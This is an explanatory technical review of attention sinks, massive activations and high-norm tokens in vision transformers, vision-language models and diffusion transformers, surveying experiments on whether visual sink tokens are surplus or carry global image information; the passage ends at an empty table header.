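# Visual attention sinks and high-norm tokens in vision-language models and diffusion transformers

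## What attention sinks, massive activations and high-norm tokens are

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of tokens and passes information between them through attention. Most current language models are transformers, as are many models that recognize or generate images. In a trained transformer, a few tokens usually behave differently from the rest. An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of the input's content. A *massive activation* is a single number inside the network that is far larger than is typical, usually in the same few places for a given model. A *high-norm token* is a token whose whole internal vector is much longer than those of other tokens. All three often occur in the same token, but they don't have to.

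Researchers first described these effects in language models and in transformers that classify images. They have since found the same effects in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, and in diffusion transformers, which generate images from noise.

### Hidden states, heads and the softmax

In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In an image, it is usually a square patch. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into squares 14 pixels wide gives 256 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, a hidden state has 4,096 entries.

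Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's hidden state instead of replacing it, so a block with an output near zero leaves it almost unchanged.

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector shorter than the hidden state. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to (a dot product, divided by the square root of the key's dimension), which gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

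weight on token j = exp(score of j) / [exp(score of 1) + … + exp(score of n)]

The attention weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With causal attention, which language models use to generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With bidirectional attention, it can also attend to later tokens.

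The sum-to-one rule is a problem when a query matches nothing, because the head must still distribute its full weight. An example with made-up numbers shows the usual solution. The sequence has a start token and three ordinary tokens, A, B and C, and each value vector has two entries.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 0.984 | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.020, −0.010) |
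| A | 1 | 0.007 | (3, 1) | (0.020, 0.007) |
| B | 0 | 0.002 | (−2, 4) | (−0.005, 0.010) |
| C | 1 | 0.007 | (1, −3) | (0.007, −0.020) |
| Output | | 1 | | about (0.04, −0.01) |

The start token takes 98% of the weight but contributes almost nothing to the output, so a hidden state of (2, 5) becomes (2.04, 4.99). (Real heads pass the output through one more matrix, which doesn't affect the argument.) Without the start token, and with the other scores unchanged, the weights on A, B and C rise to 42%, 16% and 42%. The output becomes (1.38, −0.22), which moves the hidden state to (3.38, 4.78), even though none of the tokens matched. With the start token present, the head can still respond to a real match. If a match raises A's score from 1 to 10, A takes 98% of the weight and the output is about (2.95, 0.98).

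Researchers call this pattern a no-op, a step that does nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes it as one of the earliest and most influential explanations of sinks. Experiments also support it. In one that the survey cites, adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one, cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

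*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink, no-ops and broadcasts, which look identical in an attention map. A strong sink with a tiny output must have a tiny value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues prove that if a sink takes at least 1 − ε of the weight and the output is no longer than δ, the sink's value vector can be no longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε), where V is the length of the longest value vector. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector is of ordinary size, so every token that attends to it receives roughly the same sizeable addition. They found both kinds in the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. Sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers had ordinary values.

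Su and colleagues define a sink partly by its low information content, but whether sinks among image tokens carry little information is still disputed. Fesser and colleagues define a sink only by the attention it receives, which seems safer because it leaves that question open.

### First findings in language models

In 2019, researchers noticed that heads in the language model BERT put much of their attention on separator tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to run over very long texts with limited memory. The obvious way to save memory was to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but this made the model's predictions much worse. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On a book of 65,000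 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020.

The position of those four tokens mattered, but their content hardly did, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to two properties of attention. The weights must sum to one, so surplus weight has to go somewhere, and causal attention lets every later token attend to the first ones. They also trained small models with a dedicated, learnable token at the start of every text, and these models needed only that token to stay stable.

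Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 hidden-state entries for a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first period or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. In other models they occurred in different dimensions, and in some of those models they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of".

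When they set the four entries to zero in one layer, average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the entries to their average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values, but they don't have to vary with the input, so they act like a fixed bias term. Attention also concentrated on exactly the tokens containing these entries from the next layer onward.

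In models trained the usual way, massive activations seem to cause attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) reports that removing the feed-forward contributions behind the first token's massive activations reduced the sink rate from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain the link in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Most modern language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a block processes it. If a few entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so the token yields nearly the same key whatever word it stands for. A head can then learn to direct surplus attention weight to that nearly constant key.

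But this link depends on the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding a normalization step at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are (46.0% to 44.7%). Another variant reduced the largest activation to 153 but raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that a different change to training also suppressed massive activations without removing the sinks. Standard models seem to form sinks through massive activations, but sinks can also form in other ways.

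### First findings in vision transformers

A vision transformer applies bidirectional attention to image patches, usually together with a class token, an extra token that summarizes the image. The first patch has no special role, and the unusual tokens appear at other positions.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of DINOv2's output tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as those of the rest. These high-norm tokens sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbors, typically plain background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

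Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the tokens to find out what they contained. A token's position in the image was harder to recover from a high-norm token than from a normal one (22.8% accuracy against 41.7%), but the class of the whole image was easier to recover. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy from one randomly chosen high-norm token and 17.1% from a normal patch token. They concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image, and lose information about the patch itself. They then trained models with a few register tokens, which are extra learnable tokens with no image content, and the high norms disappeared from the patches. With DINOv2, a method that finds objects from patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark. With OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, the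 same method did slightly worse.

Sun, Chen and colleagues instead interpret registers as another constant bias. They replaced every register's hidden state, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to the image being classified. Classification accuracy in the largest model stayed at 87.0%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a classifier can extract information from a token even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Classification accuracy is also a narrow test of what the network uses.

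Retraining large encoders to add registers takes a lot of compute, and Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that it may be unnecessary. In one OpenCLIP model, they traced the high norms to fewer than ten neurons (single units inside the feed-forward block) in layer 6. High attention from the class token appeared directly after the high norms, which suggests that in this model the high-norm tokens form first and the sinks follow. They could move the high-norm token anywhere, including onto an extra, untrained token outside the image, by copying the neurons' highest activation to the chosen position and setting it to zero elsewhere. With this extra token, called a test-time register, DINOv2 scored 49.1 on a segmentation benchmark, up from 48.2 and equal to the version with trained registers. Switching the neurons off entirely lowered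 the OpenCLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, by about 20%. A later paper, *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026), also uses "test-time register" for high-norm behavior already present in an unmodified model.

Su and colleagues conclude that registers move the sink from background patches to a controlled place but do not eliminate it. Fesser and colleagues confirmed this in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, where the registers took over most of the sink attention. Most of these registers had the small values of a no-op, and a smaller group had the ordinary values of a broadcast. The survey's open questions include how sinks develop during training and what makes their value vectors shrink.

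### Three different measurements

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating three quantities as one.

Attention received is the average weight that other tokens place on a given token. The cutoffs for calling a token a sink vary widely. Su and colleagues flag a token if the total attention it receives is many times the average, for example 1,000 times. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision-language models, counts an image token as a sink if it lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly.

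The norm of a token is the length of its whole vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Darcet and colleagues chose a high-norm threshold of 150 for DINOv2 by eye, from a distribution of norms with two clear humps. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) selects the 2% of tokens with the highest norms, which flags tokens even in a model with no outliers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) applies the threshold of 75 to the vision encoder CLIP and calls the tokens above it sinks, although the threshold doesn't use attention weights.

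Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation as a single entry of a hidden state with a magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to image tokens in vision-language models. They use the sink dimensions, the few dimensions in which the underlying language model has its massive activations. A token's score is its largest entry in those dimensions divided by the root mean square of its whole hidden state. They classify a token as a sink token if it scores 20 or more, even if it receives little attention.

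A massive activation makes a hidden state long, but a hidden state can also be long without one. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, each 0.2 in size, so that its length is 12.8. If one entry, in a sink dimension, changes to 2,000, the length becomes about 2,000 and the score of Kang and colleagues rises from 1 to 64, the maximum possible. If every entry of the original is instead multiplied by ten, the length becomes 128, but no entry stands out and the score is still 1. In a model that rescales hidden states before attention, the rescaling removes this second change before it can affect the token's key, so length alone does not attract attention.

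Measurements on real models also show that attention sinks and tokens with long hidden-state vectors only partly overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested how well vector length identifies the image tokens that receive extreme attention in seven vision-language models with strong sinks. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other token, where 50% is guessing. The mean was 80.1%, but the lowest was 25.0%, which means that in this model the sinks usually had *shorter* vectors than other image tokens. This is evidence against vector length as a general test for sinks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the length criterion to Kang and colleagues, whose actual sink-dimension score uses single entries in fixed dimensions and was not among the six detectors compared. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) also finds a partial overlap in vision transformers,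 where some tokens with very large norms fall below its attention threshold.

### Vision-language models and diffusion transformers

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder, usually a pretrained vision transformer, turns the image into tokens. A small network called a projector converts each token into a vector that the language model can take as input. The language model then processes a single sequence, which in the layout Kang and colleagues describe consists of the system instructions, the image tokens, and the user's question, followed by the answer as the model writes it.

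The encoder, which uses bidirectional attention, can therefore produce high-norm tokens before the language model is involved, and the language model, which uses causal attention, can produce massive activations of its own. A *visual sink token* is an image token that acts as an attention sink in the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses LLaMA-2 as its language model, Kang and colleagues found that visual sink tokens have their large entries in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as in text. Because the image precedes the question and attention is causal, the question cannot change an image token's hidden state, including whether it has a massive activation. The question can only change how much weight the text tokens place on that image token.

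A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Training mixes clean image tokens z₀ with noise ε in proportions set by a timestep t, and the network learns to undo the mixing. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train register tokens into the generator and have the network estimate the clean tokens. Subtracting the noisy tokens from that estimate and dividing by 1 − t gives the direction in which to move them. Suppose the noisy version is t·z₀ + (1 − t)·ε, and one entry is 2 in the clean tokens and −1 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the network receives −0.25. If it correctly estimates 2, the direction is 2.25/0.75 = 3, and a step of 0.1 in t moves the entry to 0.05. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 0 and repeats such steps until t = 1.

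The same transformer runs at every denoising step, so it needs an input that indicates how much noise remains. A small network usually converts the timestep into scaling and shifting factors, which the transformer applies to the normalized hidden states in each layer. A patch token's hidden state therefore varies with both layer and timestep, and a measurement of its norm has to specify both.

Models also differ in whether their tokens represent patches of pixels, patches of a compressed version of the image, or features from a pretrained vision encoder. In the last case, any high-norm tokens the encoder produces become part of the data the generator learns to imitate.

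Diffusion transformers take in text prompts in one of two main ways. With cross-attention, image tokens attend to the text through a separate attention block. With joint attention, text and image tokens form one sequence and share a single softmax, so any weight a head places on text leaves less for the image, and a sink can form among the text tokens or the image tokens. Attention in these models is normally bidirectional, meaning every token can attend to every other, so the reason Xiao and colleagues gave for sinks at the first position does not apply.

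## The view that attention on visual sink tokens is surplus

A vision-language model that answers a question about an image places part of its attention on patches unrelated to the question. Kang and colleagues argue that this attention is surplus, that a few image tokens attract it regardless of which word the model is processing, and that the model would answer about as well without those tokens. Their conference poster calls the attention weights on these tokens a free "attention budget", and they built a method that moves some of it to other image tokens.

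### From attention maps to a score

The argument starts from attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which show how much weight a given word places on each image patch. In one image, "knife" and "cup" both placed high weight on the same few irrelevant patches. Other images showed the same pattern, for words in the question as well as words in the answer.

Later words cannot change an image token's hidden state, so a token that attracts attention from every word probably does so because of that state. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states of relevant and irrelevant patches that both received high attention. Only the irrelevant ones had very large entries in the sink dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The dimensions differ between language models (2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B), but in each model these image tokens and the start token had large entries in the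 same dimensions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the large entries appeared in layer 2, as they do in text.

They turned this observation into their sink-dimension score, φ. For a hidden state x with D entries, it is

φ(x) = max |x[d]| over the sink dimensions d, divided by √((x[1]² + … + x[D]²) / D)

A token with φ of at least 20 counts as a sink token. The table works through two invented tokens with 4,096 entries each.

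| | Ordinary image token | Sink token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry 1415 | 3 | 40 |
| Entry 2533 | −6 | −100 |
| Each of the other 4,094 entries | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Sum of squares | 4,139 | 15,694 |
| Root mean square | 1.005 | 1.957 |
| φ | 6 / 1.005 = 5.97 | 100 / 1.957 = 51.1 |

These values are close to real ones. In the example Kang and colleagues illustrate, a relevant image token scored 5.8, while an irrelevant image token and the start token both scored between 51 and 55.

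Squaring φ and dividing by D gives the share of the token's squared length that sits in its largest sink dimension. That share is 0.9% for the ordinary token in the table, 64% for the sink token, and 9.8% at the threshold of 20. Kang and colleagues chose this threshold from a plot of 100 questions from MME, a general benchmark for vision-language models, in which the image tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low φ and one with high φ.

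The score works as intended in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) computed it for 25 vision-language models and found that 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, or seven or eight of 576, passed the threshold. But in 21 of the 25 models, between 83% and 100% of image tokens passed. Two of those models, Qwen2-VL-7B (99%) and InternVL2-8B (100%), are among the six that Kang and colleagues studied. The sink dimensions are elevated in nearly every image token of these models, so a high value there does not distinguish sinks from other tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the score also labels meaningful image tokens as sinks.

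Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. Ngnawé and colleagues tried a single higher cutoff, a cutoff scaled to each model's width, and one calibrated for each model. None separated the models whose image tokens have massive activations from those whose image tokens don't. To separate them, they used a stricter test, which requires an entry at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. Ten of the 25 models passed on at least some images. LLaVA-1.5-7B narrowly failed, reaching at most 877 times the median.

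So φ is a reasonable way to find sinks in the LLaVA-1.5 models but a poor general definition of them. If 99% of a model's image tokens count as sinks, then claiming that the model doesn't need its sinks means claiming that it hardly needs the image, which can't be right. The surplus view has to be about the few tokens that receive extreme attention, however one finds them.

### Are the tokens uninformative?

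Kang and colleagues also checked where sink tokens lie in images whose objects had been outlined by people. In the Pascal VOC dataset, 90.5% of sink tokens lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. This is weak evidence that sinks are uninformative, because almost any choice of patches would land mostly in the background.

In the ten models with massive activations on image tokens, Ngnawé and colleagues measured how far each image token extends in the average direction of the others before the language model's first layer. The token that later developed a massive activation usually shared little with the rest of the image. In nine of the models, it ranked in the lowest tenth on this measure in 43% to 97% of the relevant images. The tenth model had only five such images, and the pattern held in all of them. Knowing whether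 a patch was background added little to the prediction of which token would develop a massive activation.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* supports the surplus view more directly. Using the threshold of 20, it found that the tokens that later act as sinks were already nearly the same across images when they entered the language model, with a similarity above 0.95. Such vectors can't contain much about any one image, although a similarity of 0.95 allows some variation.

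### Hiding the sink tokens from the text

Kang and colleagues tested whether the model needs these tokens by blocking the text from attending to them. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they took the image tokens with φ of at least 20 and set every text token's attention scores for them to minus infinity, which reduces the attention weights to zero. For comparison, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens at each layer.

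POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Half of the questions name an absent object, and some of these objects often appear alongside the ones in the picture. Blocking the sink tokens had little effect on POPE performance, while blocking random tokens lowered it significantly.

The drop in the random condition is the more puzzling result. Blocking eight of 576 tokens hides only 1.4% of the image in any one layer, and with a fresh draw at each of 30 layers, about two thirds of the tokens would never be blocked. Vision-language models often keep most of their POPE accuracy after losing a substantial fraction of their image tokens at random, so such a small intervention should not matter much. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the random condition, unlike the sink condition, is inconsistent across layers, and that forcing weights to zero creates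 a situation that did not occur in training. The lack of damage from blocking the sinks is probably more trustworthy than the size of the gap between the two conditions.

In a related test on the same model and benchmark, Kang and colleagues hid the image from whole attention heads. They selected heads that place at least 20% of their weight on the image and direct most of that weight to tokens other than sinks. Hiding the image from these heads hurt POPE performance more than hiding it from random heads. Performance stayed fairly stable when they hid the image from all the other heads, including those that attend mainly to sinks.

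In the masking test, a sink token could still affect the answer in two ways. Kang and colleagues blocked attention only from text tokens, so image tokens later in the sequence could still attend to the sinks, and the text could then attend to those image tokens. Because the large entries first appear in layer 2, the text could also attend directly to the sink tokens before they qualified as sinks. POPE is also a narrow test. A token could hold information about the type of scene, the lighting or the number of objects without affecting whether the model finds a skateboard in the picture. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) starts from the possibility that sinks are useful.

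Deleting the tokens before the first layer closes both routes. *VisiPruner* (2025) did this for an example image and measured where the attention went in the third layer. The visual sinks had held 0.0534 of the weight. After their removal, the weight on sink tokens in the system prompt rose by 0.0505, or 95% of that amount. This suggests that masking does so little damage because the freed weight goes mostly to other sinks, not to patches that would change the output. The amount of weight freed in this example was also small, only about 5% of the total.

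### How a large weight can add little

In a no-op, the sink adds little despite its large weight because its value vector is short. To find out whether visual sinks work this way, Kang and colleagues measured the contribution of image token j to text token i as the length of

(weight of i on j) × (hidden state of j) × W

where W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into what the head adds to the text token. Suppose the last two factors give a vector of length 1 for an ordinary image token and 0.04 for a sink. If the text token places 1% of its weight on the ordinary token and 20% on the sink, the contributions are

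- ordinary token: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010
- sink token: 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008

The sink receives twenty times the attention weight but contributes less. Kang and colleagues averaged this contribution over text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, again on POPE, and found that sink tokens contributed far less than image tokens in general. *VisiPruner* likewise found that visual sinks have much smaller value vectors.

The contribution test improves on the masking test by leaving the model unaltered, but it measures only the length of each contribution and ignores its direction. Many ordinary contributions may partly cancel each other, so a short vector that always points the same way could matter more than its length suggests.

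### Repetitions on newer models

Kang and colleagues ran both tests on a single model from 2023. Zhang and colleagues have since run similar tests on models from 2024 to 2026, defining sinks by the attention tokens receive instead of by φ. They first tested whether the sinks depend on the question by replacing each question with a generic prompt. The set of sinks stayed almost the same, with an overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) between 0.73 and 0.92.

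Zhang and colleagues then found a simple reason for the extra attention in four models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B). Once the average image key is subtracted, a visual sink's key points in almost exactly the same direction as the text sink's key, with a median cosine between 0.95 and 1.00. Any query that gives a high score to the text sink therefore also gives a high score to the visual sink. When they copied the text sink's key into eight random image tokens, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. This is good evidence for the surplus view, because it shows that image tokens can attract nearly all of this attention without any relevant content.

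They also used this finding to remove sinks more gently. They reset the component of each sink's key along the text sink's direction to the median for image tokens, and left queries and values unchanged. They tested this method on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of sinks' contribution relative to full output | V* accuracy before → after removal | Answers unchanged |
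| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

The three-point loss for InternVL3.5-8B may be noise, since its accuracy fell by one point on a second fine-detail benchmark and rose by one point on a third. The freed attention went back to the text sink, as in *VisiPruner*.

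Zhang and colleagues also checked the direction of the sinks' value vectors, which were less than a tenth of the usual length and pointed roughly the same way as the text sink's value vector (a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8). Leaving out the sinks' contribution barely rotated the attention output, which kept a cosine of at least 0.98 with the original. In these four models, then, visual sinks make a small contribution that the text sink already supplies.

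In one supporting experiment, discarding half or three quarters of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens partway through the network left its answers on V* unchanged, whether the sinks were kept or dropped. This shows little about sinks in particular, because the model could lose most of its image tokens at that depth and still give the same answers.

Ngnawé and colleagues intervened on the massive activations instead of the attention. For each of their ten models, they estimated the direction that makes a particular feed-forward block produce a massive activation, and removed it from that block's input for every image token. This eliminated the massive activations on image tokens in six models and made them 45% to 81% less common in the others. In eight of the ten models, 1,599 of 1,600 answers on POPE stayed the same, and scores for open questions and captions barely changed. Only about 610 of the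 1,600 questions had an image with a massive activation, and the intervention removed it in about 500 of these. The result is still strong evidence that the models don't need these activations to answer yes-or-no questions.

Their experiments with altered images support this. In nine of the ten models, changing each pixel's color values by at most one step out of 255 was enough to create or remove a massive activation on an image token. Across all their attacks, including some with larger changes, the yes-or-no answer stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts.

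The other two models, Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, behaved differently when writing captions. The intervention left 53% of Molmo2-8B's captions unchanged and only 13% of Pixtral-12B's. Removing a random direction left 88% and 63% unchanged, respectively, so the massive activations do affect the wording. They don't seem to improve the captions, since Pixtral-12B's caption score rose after the intervention, as did its accuracy on open questions, by 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change in Pixtral-12B's single-letter answers. In chains of reasoning of up to 192 tokens, they found that removing the sinks barely shifted its next-token probabilities. But they altered only the keys, and they compared the probabilities on text written by the unedited model, so small differences could not build up into different wording.

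Gemma-4, Google's open model family from 2026, is the clearest exception to the surplus view. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. When a large image sits between the start of the text and the question, the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink in these layers. A few image tokens then take 62% to 80% of the attention on the image, and unlike the sinks in the other four models, they have value vectors of ordinary size. The length of their contribution was 100% to 120% of the length of the layer's full output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing their contribution changed the output's direction substantially, with a cosine similarity between the original and changed outputs of 0.67 in the largest of the three models and 0.02 in the smallest.

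Zhang and colleagues interpret these tokens as substitutes for the text sink. When they shrank the image until the whole prompt fit inside the window, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and much of the difference went to the text before the image. The smaller image was also coarser, which may have contributed to the change. In Gemma-4, the attention on visual sinks is not surplus in Kang and colleagues' sense, because it carries most of what these layers pass on. Whether the model's answers depend on this attention is untested, because the key edit failed to remove the sinks and there is no accuracy figure for the model without them.

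## The view that visual sink tokens carry information about the whole image

In their masking test, Kang and colleagues selected image tokens by their values in the language model's sink dimensions. *To Sink or Not to Sink*, by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, argues that this criterion misses a second kind of sink, tokens that are already unusual when they leave the vision encoder. It describes these tokens as summaries of the image that most vision-language models use badly.

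### Encoder sinks and language-model sinks

An *encoder sink* is an image token that has a high norm in the vision encoder. A *language-model sink* has an ordinary norm there but develops a massive activation inside the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *To Sink or Not to Sink* counts a token as an encoder sink if its encoder norm exceeds 100. Most tokens stay below 60, and typically only three to five of the 576 exceed 100, so the exact cutoff matters little. For language-model sinks, the paper uses Kang and colleagues' score with their threshold of 20.

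Language-model sinks have their largest entries in the sink dimensions, 1415 and 2533, while encoder sinks, late in the language model, have theirs in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. The masking test therefore probably left most encoder sinks in place, so its result provides little evidence about them.

Both kinds of sink receive more attention than other image tokens. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27%, and any other image token 0.15%. Summed over all 576 image tokens, these figures come to roughly 100%, so they appear to be shares of the attention on the image. If so, each encoder sink receives six or seven times as much as the average image token, and the encoder sinks together receive about 5% of the attention on the image.

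That is far below the cutoff of 100 times the average that Zhang and colleagues use, although they measure at the layer where sinks are strongest. They also found that whether a vision-language model has such extreme sinks depends largely on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models. Visual sinks receive 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and about a quarter in InternVL3.5-8B. The extreme sinks in newer models and the encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B are probably mostly different phenomena.

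### What researchers have read out of encoder sinks

*To Sink or Not to Sink* examines the content of encoder sinks in three ways. One is to map how much attention each patch gives a particular token in the encoder's second-to-last layer. An ordinary token receives attention mainly from its neighbors, while a sink receives it from across the foreground in one head and across the background in another. The paper infers that sinks hold broad context, but the map is weak evidence about their content because it shows which tokens attend to the sink, not which tokens the sink attends to.

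In the second, more informative method, the researchers blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so that each token passed through all the layers without mixing with the others. They then converted each token's final hidden state into a word. In 300 images of cats and 300 of people, encoder sinks often produced words for the main object, and other tokens did so far less often. Encoder sinks typically sit on background patches, so the encoder must have moved this information there.

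They also trained linear classifiers on tokens from two encoders, CLIP (used in LLaVA-1.5) and SigLIP, using photographs from the COCO dataset. For each image, they compared the average of the sink tokens with the average of five other tokens chosen at random.

| What the classifier predicts | Chance | CLIP, other tokens → sinks | SigLIP, other tokens → sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class of the object | 10% | 51.2% → 86.5% | 64.7% → 85.0% |
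| Brightness of the image | 25% | 36.1% → 65.3% | 51.5% → 72.2% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25% | 44.7% → 55.5% | 49.5% → 59.9% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25% | 29.5% → 31.0% | 28.0% → 34.5% |

The sinks clearly contain information about the particular image, mostly about what is in it and much less about where it is. But five random patches are a weak baseline because they often miss the object. The average of all patches would have been a stronger baseline, and without that comparison the classifier results don't show that sinks hold anything the rest of the image lacks.

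### Answering questions from the sinks alone

If encoder sinks summarize the image, they should help with questions about the whole image but be of little use for questions about details. GPT-4o rated 600 image-question pairs on how complex the image was and how much of it the question concerned. With only the encoder sinks as visual input, models did well on simple images with global questions. On complex images with local questions, they did better without the sinks.

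The researchers then retrained LLaVA-7B with a separate projector for encoder sinks and tested it on standard benchmarks, including MathVista, which contains math problems with figures, and MME, which scores each subtask out of 200.

| Task | All image tokens | Only encoder sinks | Without encoder sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista, algebra | 26.7% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| MathVista, geometry | 23.4% | 28.9% | 21.8% |
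| MME, code reasoning | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| MME, reading text | 130.0 | 130.0 | 132.5 |
| MME, position of objects | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 69.6% | 65.3% | 68.9% |

In the middle column, the model scores higher at algebra, geometry and code with about 0.5% of the image tokens than with the complete image. These gains are hard to interpret because the model barely does better than guessing on these tasks. MME adds the percentage of yes-or-no questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so random guessing scores 75 on average. All three scores for code reasoning are below 75. Accuracy in the twenties is also close to the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options.

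A model that can't interpret a geometric figure may do better when it sees less of it, because it then relies on the text of the question. Ruling this out would require the model's score with no image, which the paper doesn't report. The result for reading text is harder to explain this way, since 130 is well above chance. But on TextVQA, a larger test of reading text in photographs, the much smaller TinyLLaVA-0.5B scored 47.3%, and a retrained version that saw only sinks scored 30.1%.

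The last column is more direct evidence of whether the model needs its encoder sinks. Removing them lowered the algebra score by 2.9 points (eight questions out of 281) and the geometry score by 1.7 (four out of 239), but slightly improved all three MME scores. By the paper's own figures, then, LLaVA-7B hardly depends on them when it has the other tokens.

### Two methods for making better use of them

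The training-free method in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, sink-to-the-front, moves the encoder sinks and their position information to the front of the image tokens. Under causal attention, every other image token can then attend to them.

The gains were small. In six models, accuracy on MathVista rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points, or 2 to 18 of its 1,000 questions. The total MME score, out of 2,800, changed by −1 to +34 points. The average over four general benchmarks rose by at most 0.4 points. The researchers report significance tests on MME and MathVista for four of the models. The results were clearly significant for Molmo-7B (p = 0.005), narrowly significant for InternVL and Phi-3.5 (p = 0.044 and 0.049), and not significant for DeepSeek-VL (p = 0.39).

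The trained method, DIYSink, gives encoder sinks and other image tokens separate projectors, because a shared projector may handle such different vectors poorly. It has two versions, which differ in how they set the use of each kind of token. In one, the model classifies the image as symbolic or photographic and the question as holistic or local, then keeps only the sinks, only the other tokens, or both. In the other, a small network takes the question as input and outputs one weight for the sinks and one for the other tokens. The table gives results for the version with learned weights. GQA consists of questions about objects and their relations in photographs.

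| Model | GQA | MathVista, algebra | MathVista, geometry | MME, code reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
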